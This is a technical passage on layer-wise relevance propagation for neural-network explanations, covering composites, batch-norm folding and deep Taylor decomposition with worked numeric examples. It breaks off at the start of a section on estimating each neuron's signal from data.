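Shrikumar and colleagues got their cleanest DNA maps by using different rules in different layers, and most people who run LRP on deep networks now do something similar. An assignment of rules to layers is called a composite. Before applying one, the user chooses the score to explain and canonises the network, which means rewriting it as an equivalent network with simpler layers. Julia-XAI's *Creating an LRP Analyzer* describes removing the softmax, then canonising the network, and then applying a composite.

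### Choosing the score

In *Tutorial*, Montavon (2016) runs VGG-16 on a photograph of a castle. The highest logits are 11.03 for "castle", 9.52 for "church" and 9.40 for "monastery".

A map of the castle logit shows what raised or lowered the evidence for a castle, regardless of the effect on other classes. A tower that adds as much to the "church" logit as to the "castle" logit gets strong positive relevance, although it does not help decide between them. Subtracting the church logit removes this shared evidence. The difference of 1.51 is the logarithm of the ratio of the two softmax probabilities, so a map of the difference shows what made "castle" 4.5 times as probable as "church".

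The table uses invented numbers for a linear classifier with two classes and three features. The last row shows gradient times input for the probability.

| Score to explain | Value | Tower | Battlements | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle logit | 11 | 8 | 4 | −1 |
| Church logit | 9.5 | 8 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Castle logit minus church logit | 1.5 | 0 | 5 | −3.5 |
| Castle probability | 0.82 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.52 |

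The tower dominates the castle logit and vanishes from the difference. It also vanishes from the probability, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. In general, if $G_i^k$ is gradient times input of feature $i$ for logit $k$, and $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$, the derivative of the softmax gives

$$x_i \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c \Big( G_i^c - \sum_k p_k\, G_i^k \Big).$$

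This compares class $c$ with a probability-weighted average of all the classes. With two classes, it is the difference map multiplied by $p_c(1 - p_c)$, which is 0.15 at a probability of 0.82 but only 0.001 at 0.999. So the map's values shrink as the prediction becomes more certain, and they don't add up to the probability. Starting LRP from the probability, 0.82, instead of the logit, 11, with no other change doesn't explain the probability either, since it only rescales the logit map.

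For most purposes, the choice is therefore between a logit and a difference of logits. The logit is suited to finding what in an image looks like a castle, and the difference to finding what makes it look more like a castle than a church.

According to Julia-XAI's *API Reference*, the toolkit sets the output's relevance to 1 by default. If the logit is positive, starting from 1 instead of the logit doesn't change the ranking of pixels, but classes with logits of 11 and 2 get maps with the same total relevance. If the logit is negative, it reverses the signs. Suppose a logit of −4 comes from contributions of 2 and −6. Starting from −4, LRP-0 returns 2 and −6. Starting from 1, it returns −0.5 and 1.5, so positive relevance marks evidence against the class.

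Z-plus handles a negative logit poorly even when propagation starts from the true value, because it assigns the whole −4 to the one input that supported the class. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) warn in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* that the alpha-beta rule can invert every sign in the map this way.

### Folding batch normalisation

Many image networks follow each convolution (a linear layer that applies the same weights at every position) with batch normalisation. At prediction time, this layer takes a neuron's total $z$, subtracts a stored mean $\mu$, divides by a stored standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies by a learned scale $s$ and adds a learned shift $t$. Substituting $z = \sum_i a_i w_i + b$ gives

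$$y = s\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + t = \sum_i a_i \Big( \frac{s}{\sigma} w_i \Big) + \Big[ \frac{s}{\sigma}(b - \mu) + t \Big].$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear neuron with rescaled weights and a new bias, shown in square brackets. Replacing the two layers with this one leaves every output unchanged. (In practice, $\sigma$ is the square root of the stored variance plus a tiny constant.)

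Folding can still change the relevances. For example, a neuron with inputs (1, 1), weights (1, −1.5) and no bias has $z = -0.5$. If its batch normalisation has $\mu = -2$, $\sigma = 0.5$, $s = 1$ and $t = 0$, the output is $(-0.5 + 2)/0.5 = 3$. The folded neuron has weights (2, −3) and a bias of 4, and also outputs 3. Before folding, the batch normalisation counts as a layer with one input, which contributes −1, and a constant of 4. The output's relevance is 3.

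| Rule | Network | Input 1 | Input 2 | Held by constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | Either | 2 | −3 | 4 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | Unfolded | 0.5 | −0.75 | 3 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | Folded | 1.5 | −2.25 | 3 |
| Z-plus | Unfolded | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Z-plus | Folded | 1 | 0 | 2 |

LRP-0 gives the same relevance shares on the folded and unfolded networks, because the intermediate total cancels out. The epsilon rule gives different shares, because its stabiliser acts a second time in the unfolded network, on a total of only −0.5. Z-plus on the unfolded network discards that negative total, so no relevance reaches the inputs, even though the first input raised the output.

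Ignoring the batch normalisation is worse. If that layer passes its relevance of 3 straight down, LRP-0 in the linear layer divides by −0.5 and returns −6 and 9, with the signs reversed. The preset composite in Julia-XAI's *Assigning LRP Rules to Layers* gives batch normalisation such a pass-through rule, so it is important to fold these layers before applying the composite. In Zennit, a layer without a rule keeps its ordinary gradient, which is 2 here and would double the relevance.

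Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* explains that two consecutive linear layers can produce a different map from the single layer that equals their product. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2023), which studies canonisation together with rule tuning, notes that methods based only on the gradient of the whole network avoid this problem because they return the same map for any two implementations of one function.

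Folding also works when batch normalisation comes directly before a linear layer. The linear layer's weights absorb the scale, and its bias absorbs the constant $t - s\mu/\sigma$ multiplied by the original weights. If the layer is a convolution that pads its input with zeros, the result is inexact at the edges, because the padding is added after batch normalisation. Batch normalisation with a ReLU on both sides cannot be folded and needs its own rule. Julia-XAI's example network contains one such layer. Layer normalisation, common in transformers, also needs its own rule, because it computes its mean and variance from each input.

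### Max-pooling and residual sums

Suppose a max-pooling window contains activations of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and its output has a relevance of 4. Zennit assigns all of it to the largest activation, as the ordinary gradient does. Montavon's tutorial treats max-pooling as average pooling in the backward pass, so the activations receive 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.

Giving all the relevance to the largest activation matches the function the network computed. But if the second activation rose from 3.99 to 4.01, all the relevance would jump to its position. The averaging version changes smoothly but gives relevance to activations that had no effect on the output.

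Residual networks such as ResNet-50 add a block's input to its output. Zennit splits the relevance of this sum in proportion to the two terms, so terms of 3 and 1 get three quarters and one quarter of it. When the terms nearly cancel, the shares become large, so terms of 5 and −4 would get 5 and −4 times the relevance. LRP-0 has the same problem inside a neuron.

PyTorch code often adds the two branches of a residual block with a plus sign, to which Zennit cannot attach a rule. Zennit's canoniser for ResNets replaces the plus sign with an explicit layer. Without that step, the ordinary gradient would copy the full relevance into both branches, doubling the total at every block. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, so the total could grow by a factor of 65,536.

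### Where the biases' relevance goes

Relevance assigned to a bias never appears in the heatmap, and folding can increase the amount left out. In the example, the linear layer had no bias, but the folded neuron has a bias of 4. Under LRP-0, this bias receives more relevance than the neuron had to distribute, because the inputs' shares sum to −1.

Zennit can set biases to zero during the backward pass, so that all the relevance is divided among the inputs. Whether this is sensible depends on the rule. With z-plus, the first input of the folded neuron gets 3 instead of 1, and no sign changes. With LRP-0, the denominator becomes −1 and the inputs again get −6 and 9, which now add up to the correct total but both have the wrong sign.

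It is safer to keep the biases in the denominator and record the relevance they receive. After the backward pass, the relevance of the inputs, the biases and any epsilon stabilisers should add up to the starting score. If it doesn't, a layer probably has the wrong rule or no rule. Pixel relevance alone can't be used for this check, because biases can receive most of the logit, as they did in VGG-16.

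### Why the rule changes with depth

The best-known composite comes from *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, the 2019 overview by Montavon, Binder and colleagues. The composite applies LRP-0 near the output, epsilon in the middle, gamma in the lower layers and the box rule at the pixels.

The last hidden layers of VGG-16 have 4,096 neurons each and serve 1,000 classes, so many neurons contribute to several classes. LRP-0 suits these layers because it stays closest to the function and keeps evidence for a class separate from evidence against it. In the middle layers, the long stack of convolutions adds spurious variation, which LRP-epsilon reduces by damping neurons whose evidence nearly cancels. In the lower layers, LRP-gamma spreads relevance over a whole visual feature instead of picking out single pixels, which makes the map easier to read.

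There is also a mathematical reason for using gamma below. Write a neuron's relevance as its activation times a factor, $R_i = a_i c_i$. Under LRP-0 in a ReLU network, $c_i$ is the gradient. For the gamma rule, Samek and colleagues derive, in their 2020 review,

$$c_i = \sum_j (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)\, \frac{\max(0, z_j)}{z_j + \gamma P_j}\, c_j,$$

where $P_j$ is the sum of the positive contributions to neuron $j$. With γ = 0, the fraction jumps from 0 to 1 as the neuron switches on. With a larger γ it starts near 0 and grows gradually, because $z_j$ is still small while $P_j$ may be large. For the neuron with contributions of 10 and −9.99, γ = 0.25 gives a fraction of 0.004. The rule therefore smooths the gradient within a single backward pass, and the lower layers are where the gradient has accumulated the most noise.

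Montavon's code for VGG-16 gives the actual settings:

| Part of VGG-16 | Rule |
|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers | LRP-0 |
| Upper six convolutions | Epsilon, 0.25 times the layer's typical total |
| Next six convolutions | Gamma, γ = 0.25 |
| First convolution | Box |

The "typical total" is the root mean square of the totals in the layer, so epsilon adapts to the scale of each layer. After normalisation, the bounds for the box rule are −2.12 and 2.25 in the red channel. In the resulting map, the outline of the castle has positive relevance, while a traffic sign and part of a roof have negative relevance.

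Guides differ on where to use the gamma rule. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of explanation methods, places it in the upper layers of deep classifiers. Julia-XAI lists it as a rule for lower layers, and Samek and colleagues recommend it for lower-layer convolutions. The survey credits the idea of composites to the 2019 overview, which assigns gamma to the lower layers, so "upper" is probably a mistake.

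The two-layer network from the first section shows why the order matters. Its inputs are $x = (2, 1)$ and its output is 3.

| Rule in the top layer | Rule in the bottom layer | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | Gamma, γ = 1 | 0.57 | 2.43 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | LRP-0 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| LRP-0 | Z-plus | 1 | 2 |
| Z-plus | LRP-0 | 2 | 1 |

Z-plus in the top layer drops the negative path through $h_2$, and no rule in a lower layer can recover it. With LRP-0 in the top layer, $h_2$ keeps its relevance of −3 and passes it on to $x_1$. The inputs are then ranked correctly, and using gamma in the bottom layer gives relevances close to the Shapley values of 0.5 and 2.5. One tiny network proves little about large ones, but the mechanism is the same in both. A rule that favours positive contributions does the most damage near the output, because that is where the classes separate.

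### Composites against single rules

People had adopted composites because the heatmaps looked better, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues set out to measure the difference. Their composite uses epsilon or LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and alpha-beta in the convolutional layers, with or without the flat rule in the first layer. It does not use the gamma rule.

They tested how much relevance falls on the labelled object. Both datasets provide a rectangular bounding box around each object. The score $\mu$ is the positive relevance inside the box divided by the total positive relevance in the image. A weighted version, $\mu_w$, multiplies $\mu$ by the ratio of image area to box area, so that small objects count for more. A uniform map has a $\mu_w$ of 1.

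The test assumes that the network relies on the object rather than its surroundings. To check this, the researchers covered either the object or the background with the average colour. Covering the object lowered the class's logit more than covering the background did, especially for small objects.

The experiments used CaffeNet on about 10,000 images from PASCAL VOC 2007, which often show several kinds of object, and the deeper VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

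| Method | CaffeNet $\mu_w$ | CaffeNet $\mu$ | VGG-16 $\mu_w$ | VGG-16 $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat first layer | 2.72 | 0.532 | 1.90 | 0.714 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 2.66 | 0.539 | 1.70 | 0.690 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 2.13 | 0.480 | 1.35 | 0.632 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.94 | 0.470 | 1.64 | 0.710 |
| Alpha-beta throughout, α = 1 | 1.49 | 0.403 | 1.61 | 0.699 |
| Uniform map | 1.00 | 0.322 | 1.00 | 0.547 |

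On CaffeNet, every composite beat every single rule by a wide margin. LRP-0 beat alpha-beta there but came last among the real methods on VGG-16, which Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute to noisier gradients in the deeper network. Alpha-beta did poorly on CaffeNet because it tends to highlight every object in the image, whichever class it is explaining. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, its VGG-16 maps for the two animals were nearly the same, while the composite's maps distinguished them.

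The VGG-16 results don't fully support the paper's statement that composites clearly and consistently outperform other methods. On plain $\mu$, the composite with α = 1 scored lower than the alpha-beta rule used throughout with the same α. The published table also gives two VGG-16 rows the label for "α = 2 throughout", with $\mu_w$ of 1.80 and 1.70. One of these rows presumably belongs to a composite. If the 1.80 belongs to the single rule, that rule beat both composites with α = 1.

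Guided backpropagation, which lets only positive gradients through each ReLU, did better on the measure than alpha-beta with α = 1 on both networks. Yet Sarpong and Commey report an earlier finding that its maps look much the same after the network's weights are randomised. This casts doubt on the measure, because a method can evidently score well by outlining objects, whatever the network has learned. The measure also ignores negative relevance, so it can't be used to check whether a composite puts the evidence against a class in the right place.

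*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) still called the composite "best practice" when adopting it for networks in geoscience. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) credits its composite to Kohlbrenner and colleagues and uses their abbreviation, LRP-CMP, but describes a mixture of LRP-0, epsilon and gamma. Zennit's EpsilonGammaBox differs from both, using gamma in every convolution after the first. Because the name of a composite doesn't specify the rule and parameters for each layer, a report of results has to list them.

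### What choosing by hand gains and costs

A hand-made composite needs no data beyond the input it explains, so it works on a network whose training set is secret or lost. It is also fast. With the rules from the 2019 overview, Samek and colleagues computed 204 explanations per second for VGG-16, compared with 5.8 using integrated gradients and 2.4 by covering one patch of the image after another. Its behaviour is predictable because anyone can work out from the formulas how each layer treats negative evidence or a small total, as in the tables above.

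Much of the evidence, however, comes from a few image classifiers. In Samek and colleagues' perturbation test, LRP did better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, which they attribute to VGG-16's ordinary pooling layers. ResNet-50 downsamples with strided convolutions instead. Advice on the parameter α has also varied with the network. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that α = 2 worked well on CaffeNet but that α = 1 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

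The reasoning behind the composite explains why the gamma rule should be used in lower layers than the epsilon rule, but not why the switch should happen after the seventh convolution or why γ should be 0.25. There is no stated objective for comparing values, though the choice does matter. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2026) ran perturbation tests on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50 and two newer networks, and found that the maps were less faithful when γ was too small or β too large.

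## Deriving rules from a Taylor expansion

The settings in the previous section came from experience and from looking at heatmaps. Deep Taylor decomposition attempts to derive the rules instead. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) starts from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value at a chosen point plus its slope there times the distance from that point. Applying the expansion to one neuron at a time yields the w-squared, z-plus and box rules, each for a different range of inputs.

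### Expanding the whole network

Take a network with output $f(x)$ for an image $x$, and find a second image $\tilde x$ for which the output is zero. This is the root point. To first order,

$$f(x) \approx \sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\bigg|_{\tilde x} (x_p - \tilde x_p),$$

and each term of the sum can serve as the relevance of one pixel. A good root point removes the object and leaves everything else alone. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a building and a copy in which only the building is blurred.

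The nearest image with an output of zero is often not a useful root point $\tilde x$, even though it is the obvious candidate. In large networks it may look identical to the original image $x$, as with adversarial examples, so the difference $x - \tilde x$ shows a viewer nothing. It is also slow to find in a deep network, and the search can fail because the problem is not convex.

### Expanding one neuron

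A single neuron is much easier to handle. Suppose that its relevance equals its activation:

$$R_j = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big).$$

This holds exactly in a network that sums one layer of ReLU neurons. The output is $\sum_j a_j$, and because activations cannot be negative, the only root is the point where they are all zero. Expanding around that point gives each neuron a relevance equal to its activation.

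A neuron that is off has no relevance to pass on. If it is on, its slope with respect to input $i$ is $w_{ij}$, and its roots are the points $\tilde a$ where $\sum_i \tilde a_i w_{ij} + b_j = 0$. The function is linear between such a root and the actual input, so the expansion has no error:

$$R_j = \sum_i w_{ij}\,(a_i - \tilde a_i).$$

Term $i$ is the share that neuron $j$ sends to input $i$. (The ReLU has a kink at the root, and the method uses the slope on the active side.)

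The roots fill a whole plane, so someone has to pick one. Montavon and colleagues choose a direction $v$ and move from the input along it until they reach the plane, which gives $\tilde a_i = a_i - t v_i$ with $t = R_j / \sum_i v_i w_{ij}$. Substituting this into the expansion gives

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{v_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

The fractions add up to 1 for any direction that reaches the plane, so conservation is automatic.

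### Three ranges of input, three rules

If the inputs can be any real numbers, the nearest root is the solution of a small optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\tilde a} \sum_i (\tilde a_i - a_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \tilde a_i w_{ij} + b_j = 0.$$

Adding the constraint with a multiplier $\lambda$ and setting the derivative to zero gives $\tilde a_i - a_i = -\lambda w_{ij}/2$, so the shortest path to the plane runs along the weight vector. With $v_i = w_{ij}$, the general formula becomes the w-squared rule. This rule does not depend on the activations because the direction of the shortest path to a plane is the same from every starting point.

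The example neuron in the section on hand-set rules has inputs (4, 1, 1), weights (1, 2, −2) and a relevance of 4. Its nearest root is (3.56, 0.11, 1.89), and the three terms are 0.44, 1.78 and 1.78, as in that section's table.

Activations inside a ReLU network cannot be negative, but the nearest root can contain negative values. For example, inputs of (5, 0.5, 1) also give the neuron a total of 4, but the second input at the nearest root is −0.39. Montavon and colleagues avoid this by searching along a line segment where no input becomes negative. They shrink the inputs with positive weights towards zero and leave the others unchanged. At the end of the segment, only the negative contributions and the bias remain, so if the bias is zero or negative, the total must reach zero somewhere along the segment. Here $v_i$ is $a_i$ for positive weights and zero for the rest, which gives the z-plus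 rule. In the earlier example, the first two inputs shrink by two thirds, from 4 and 1 to 1.33 and 0.33, and the third stays at 1.

For pixels between $l_i$ and $h_i$, the box rule comes from ending the segment where every pixel's contribution is as low as possible. With a range of 0 to 10, the segment for the example neuron ends at (0, 0, 10), and the root lies a sixth of the way along it, at (3.33, 0.83, 2.5). The derivation assumes that zero lies within the range.

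The argument can fail when a bias is positive. If the example neuron had a bias of 3, its total would be 7, but its positive contributions sum to only 6, so shrinking them to zero would not bring the total to zero. The formula would place the root at (−0.67, −0.17, 1), outside the allowed range. Montavon and colleagues kept the biases of their own small networks at or below zero during training. For downloaded image classifiers, they treated each positive bias as an extra input that receives a share of the relevance.

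### The constant factor in deeper networks

In a deeper network, a hidden neuron's relevance comes from the layers above and no longer equals its activation. Before anyone can expand it, it has to be a known function of the neuron's inputs. The method assumes that

$$R_j \approx a_j c_j,$$

where $c_j$ is a positive constant. The constant multiplies the neuron's weights and bias alike, so it cancels from the fraction, and the three rules carry over unchanged.

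The assumption has some support if the layer above used z-plus, because then

$$R_j = a_j \sum_k \frac{w_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}^+}\, R_k.$$

The sum over $k$ is $c_j$. The journal version, *Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition* (Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues), argues that $c_j$ should change little with $a_j$, because $a_j$ is only one of many terms in the denominator. This argument leaves out $R_k$, which also varies with the activations below it.

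The two-layer network from the first section illustrates the effect. Its output is $y = 2h_1 - h_2$, and at $x = (2, 1)$ z-plus assigns all 3 units of relevance to $h_1$. As a function, this relevance is $2h_1 - h_2$, which equals $3x_2$ near that input. Expanding $3x_2$ gives 0 to $x_1$ and 3 to $x_2$. But $h_1$ is also 3, so under the assumption, $c = 1$ and the function becomes $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$. Expanding that gives 2 and 1, which is the z-plus result and ranks the inputs in the wrong order. The error comes from treating $c$ as a constant, not from the Taylor expansion. This layer is too small to be a fair test of an argument about many terms, but $R_k$ depends on the inputs in a layer of any size.

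Montavon and colleagues also tried a version without this assumption. They trained a small auxiliary network to predict each neuron's relevance from the activations below it, minimising the squared error, and then took the Taylor expansion of that network. On images of digits, the maps were about as good as those from the constant factor. They took this as evidence that the approximation was acceptable. The auxiliary network needs training data, and its maps conserve relevance only up to its prediction error.

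### The case for the derivation

Bach and colleagues introduced the alpha-beta rule with parameters that users adjusted until the heatmaps looked right. The Taylor derivation gives α = 1, β = 0 because ReLU activations are not negative, which leaves no parameters to tune. It also gives a reason for changing the rule at the pixels, which have a different range.

The supplement to the 2015 paper compares the derived rules with hand-tuned ones. Alpha-beta with α = 2 suited CaffeNet, but its maps were too sparse on GoogleNet and contained much negative relevance on digits. The maps from deep Taylor decomposition looked similar across all these networks, but the hand-tuned maps were sharper and put less relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. The paper leaves the reason for this to future work.

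In the digit experiment, a network had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Sensitivity analysis put noticeable relevance on the distractor and the empty border. Expanding the whole network around a point close to its nearest root also marked the distractor, and lost a large part of the relevance. Deep Taylor decomposition put less relevance on the distractor and lost less of the total. However, relevance on the distractor was judged only by eye, and the plots measure only whether the maps conserve relevance and avoid negative values.

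Montavon and colleagues prove that their rules conserve relevance and keep it non-negative when no bias is positive, and they call a map with both properties "consistent". They note that consistency guarantees little more than conservation alone, since a map that gives the whole score to the first pixel is consistent too. Requiring non-negative relevance also amounts to assuming that nothing in the image counts against the answer. The z-plus rule ignores negative evidence because the derivation assumes there is none.

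### Almost any split has a root

How much does the range of the inputs really decide? Take any shares $r_i$ that add up to $R_j$, and set

$$\tilde a_i = a_i - \frac{r_i}{w_{ij}}.$$

The neuron's total at this point is $R_j - \sum_i r_i = 0$, so the point is a root, and expanding around it gives exactly the shares $r_i$. If no weight is zero, every split that conserves relevance is a Taylor expansion around some root. The table lists the roots for the example neuron.

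| Rule | Root point | Distance from (4, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| W-squared | (3.56, 0.11, 1.89) | 1.33 |
| Flat | (2.67, 0.33, 1.67) | 1.63 |
| Box, inputs between 0 and 10 | (3.33, 0.83, 2.5) | 1.65 |
| Z-plus | (1.33, 0.33, 1) | 2.75 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (0.8, 0.2, 0.6) | 3.32 |
| LRP-0 | (0, 0, 0) | 4.24 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | (−1.33, −0.33, −1) | 5.85 |

Requiring non-negative inputs rules out alpha-beta with α = 2. But it allows the flat rule, which does not use the weights, and the flat rule's root is closer to the input than the z-plus rule's root.

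The w-squared root is the nearest one overall. Its values lie between 0 and 10, so for this neuron it is the nearest root in all three ranges. The third input still receives 1.78 when the inputs are unbounded numbers, 0 when they are activations and 3 when they are pixels. The three rules therefore cannot all use the nearest allowed root, which would give the same shares in each case. Montavon and colleagues restrict the search to a segment because searching the whole range can be difficult, and their choice of segment produces z-plus and the box rule. The summary table in the 2015 paper lists the nearest root in the input range as a property of the w-squared rule but not of the other two.

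### The critique by Sixt and Landgraf

*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) examines the theory for whole networks. Sixt and Landgraf wanted to explain an earlier result in *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) that the maps from most modified backward passes, including deep Taylor decomposition, do not depend on the later layers' weights.

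The analysis relies on ReLU networks being piecewise linear. A linear region is a connected set of inputs that all have the same gradient, and in deep networks these regions can be tiny. A first-order expansion is exact if the root lies in the same region as the input, but its error has no bound otherwise.

Sixt and Landgraf state in their first proposition that the roots allowed at any layer lie within the linear region of the rest of the network, from that layer up to the output. The layer-by-layer method therefore does not allow roots further from the input, although allowing them was one hope behind the method.

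The proposition seems too strong for a method that picks a separate root for each neuron. For example, $f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(x - 1)$ has an output of 5 at $x = 3$. The first neuron has its root at 0 and the second at 1, and their expansions give 3 and 2, which sum to the output. The first root lies outside the input's linear region, which begins at 1, but the expansion is still exact because the first neuron's relevance does not depend on the second neuron. Expanding the whole function would fail, since the output never reaches zero within the region. So the proposition can hold for the relevances of a layer taken together, but not for each neuron separately.

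Sixt and Landgraf also built a random, untrained network with three layers of ten neurons and no positive biases, computed the root points for 1,000 inputs under four rules, and checked whether the network had the same gradient at the root as at the input. No rule produced matching gradients in every case, and one did so in only 38.7% of cases. For that rule, 13.85% of the roots also gave exactly the same network output as the input, so the difference between the input and such a root cannot account for the output. The gradient test covers the whole network, so some harmless roots may fail it, as in the example above. Still, the method does not ensure that the roots lie where the expansion is valid.

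### Fixed and moving roots

The second proposition concerns roots that stay put when the input changes slightly. Write a hidden neuron's relevance as $R_j = g_j\,(a_j - \tilde a_j)$, where $g_j$ is the derivative of the output with respect to $a_j$. If $\tilde a_j$ is fixed, the derivative of $R_j$ with respect to $a_j$ is just $g_j$. The hidden root has dropped out, and the next expansion starts from the ordinary gradient. Repeating this down to the input leaves, apart from a constant term,

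$$R(x) = \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde x),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one and all neurons share the root $\tilde x$. With a root of zero, this is gradient times input. Fixed roots are a perfectly reasonable choice, since one could search once per linear region and reuse the result. Yet they lead straight back to the noisy gradient that the method was designed to avoid.

If the root moves with the input, its rate of movement enters the derivative. In the two-layer network, the roots of $y = 2h_1 - h_2$ are the points $(s/2,\, s)$ for any $s$, and expanding around one of them gives $h_1$ a relevance of $2h_1 - s$. Three ways of setting $s$ all give $s = 3$ at the input $(2, 1)$, and hence a relevance of 3 for $h_1$:

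| How the root moves | Relevance of $h_1$ near $(2, 1)$ | Slope in $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $s = 3$, fixed | $2x_1 + 2x_2 - 3$ | 2 |
| $s = h_2$ (z-plus) | $3x_2$ | 0 |
| $s = 3 + 10(x_1 - 2)$ | $2x_1 + 2x_2 - 3 - 10(x_1 - 2)$ | −8 |

The next expansion multiplies these slopes by distances from a root, so $h_1$ can send $x_1$ positive, zero or negative relevance depending on the root. Negative relevance is absurd here, but nothing in the theory rules it out. Sixt and Landgraf's third proposition gives the general formula, and they conclude that the theory could justify any explanation. They contrast this with Shapley values, which are the only values that satisfy a certain set of four axioms, whereas deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable result.

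Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function would remove the boundaries between regions, but each expansion would then add a higher-order derivative. A network with $n$ layers would therefore involve derivatives of order $n$, and nobody has worked out how these behave.

These propositions describe the exact recursion, which expands each relevance using its actual function. The software applies the constant-factor version. That version can avoid reducing to gradient times input, as z-plus does on the two-layer network, but only because it uses an approximation that the theorems do not cover.

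### An exchange over z-plus

In a paper with Arras and Osman, Samek, who co-wrote the deep Taylor decomposition paper, had already responded to the earlier finding of insensitivity to later layers. They tested explanations on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects, where the correct region for each question is known. Z-plus highlighted the right objects very well. They suggested that the insensitivity might become dominant only in networks with very many layers.

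Sixt and Landgraf repeated the setup with a network that answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, and compared 1,000 maps. The maps looked the same whether they asked for an explanation of the right answer or a wrong one, but highlighted different objects when they changed the question. They attribute this to the network's design, which combines an encoding of the question with every pair of image locations. The question can therefore influence the map from below the final layers, without the map depending on the answer.

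Both findings can be true. The maps showed which objects the question was about, but would not have revealed that someone had retrained the last layers to answer "sphere" instead of "cube".

The composites of the previous section avoid part of this problem by using LRP-0 in the fully connected layers. Sixt and Landgraf accept that the resulting maps change with the class, but say that z-plus in the convolutional layers still produces a fixed pattern. The layers above can only scale this pattern, for example cell by cell on an 8-by-8 grid.

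### How far the derivation justifies the rules

The derivation is sound for a single neuron once someone has chosen a direction. It shows why the box rule needs the correct pixel bounds and why positive biases need separate treatment, and it gives a reason to avoid α = 2 for a neuron like the one in the example.

The derivation does not show that z-plus is the right rule for a hidden layer. The range of the inputs allows many roots, the preference for one segment is a human choice, and the extension to deep networks treats a varying quantity as constant. Practice has also moved away from the derivation. Following it literally would mean using z-plus in every layer above the first, which is close to the uniform alpha-beta setting that failed to distinguish a dog from a cat in Kohlbrenner and colleagues' experiments. The composites that replaced it use different rules at different depths, for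 reasons unrelated to the range of the inputs.

Sixt and Landgraf object most to treating the theory as a reason to trust the method, and quote a 2022 overview that lists its "theoretical underpinning" among its main advantages. They are right on this point, because a rule derived this way is still a hand-set rule, and its maps need the same testing as any other.

*Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) builds on the Taylor framework to separate the influence of different sensors on a network's output. It names the root point and the treatment of the bias as the two design choices that the framework leaves open. Estimating the root point from data is one way to make its choice less arbitrary. Gibaru and Nyiri use no root point and obtain the classical rules by minimising an entropy.

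## Estimating from data what each neuron detects

In *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) estimate each neuron's root point from the data that pass through it. They start with linear models because a method for deep networks should at least work on the simplest network.

### Why the weights don't show the signal

Their toy model is a general form of the first section's example of a signal with interference. It builds two inputs from a quantity $y$ that the model should recover and an unrelated quantity $e$:

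$$x = y\,(1, 0) + e\,(1, 1).$$

The part $y(1,0)$ is the signal and the part $e(1,1)$ is the distractor. Weights of $(1, -1)$ recover $y$ exactly.

If $y = 1$ and $e = 2$, the input is $(3, 2)$ and the output is 1. Each rule for dividing this output between the two input components implies a guess about which part of the input is signal. The rest is the distractor, which serves as the root point because the weights cancel it.

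| Rule | Implied signal | Implied distractor | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 (weight times input) | (3, 2) | (0, 0) | (3, −2) |
| W-squared | (0.5, −0.5) | (2.5, 2.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Pattern | (1, 0) | (2, 2) | (1, 0) |

Only the method in the last row recovers the true signal. LRP-0 treats the whole input as signal, so the distractor's contributions of 2 and −2 end up in the map. They cancel in the forward pass but not in the backward pass, and Kindermans and colleagues blame them for the noise in LRP-0 heatmaps. Z-plus also gives $(1, 0)$ here, but that result depends on the value of $e$. With $e = -2$, the input is $(-1, -2)$, and the second input gets all the relevance because it makes the only positive contribution.

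The distractor largely determines the direction of the weights. If the signal stays at $(1, 0)$, changing the distractor from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 2)$ changes the required weights from $(1, -1)$ to $(1, -0.5)$, and changing it to $(1, 0.5)$ changes them to $(1, -2)$. Changing the signal to $(1, 0.5)$ while the distractor stays at $(1, 1)$ only rescales the weights, to $(2, -2)$. So the weights describe how to extract the signal, but the signal's direction has to be estimated from data.

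In some datasets, the best weights do point along the signal. This happens when the only disturbance is independent noise of equal strength in every input, which no choice of weights can subtract. Whether real networks have structured distractors is an empirical question.

### Scoring an estimate of the signal

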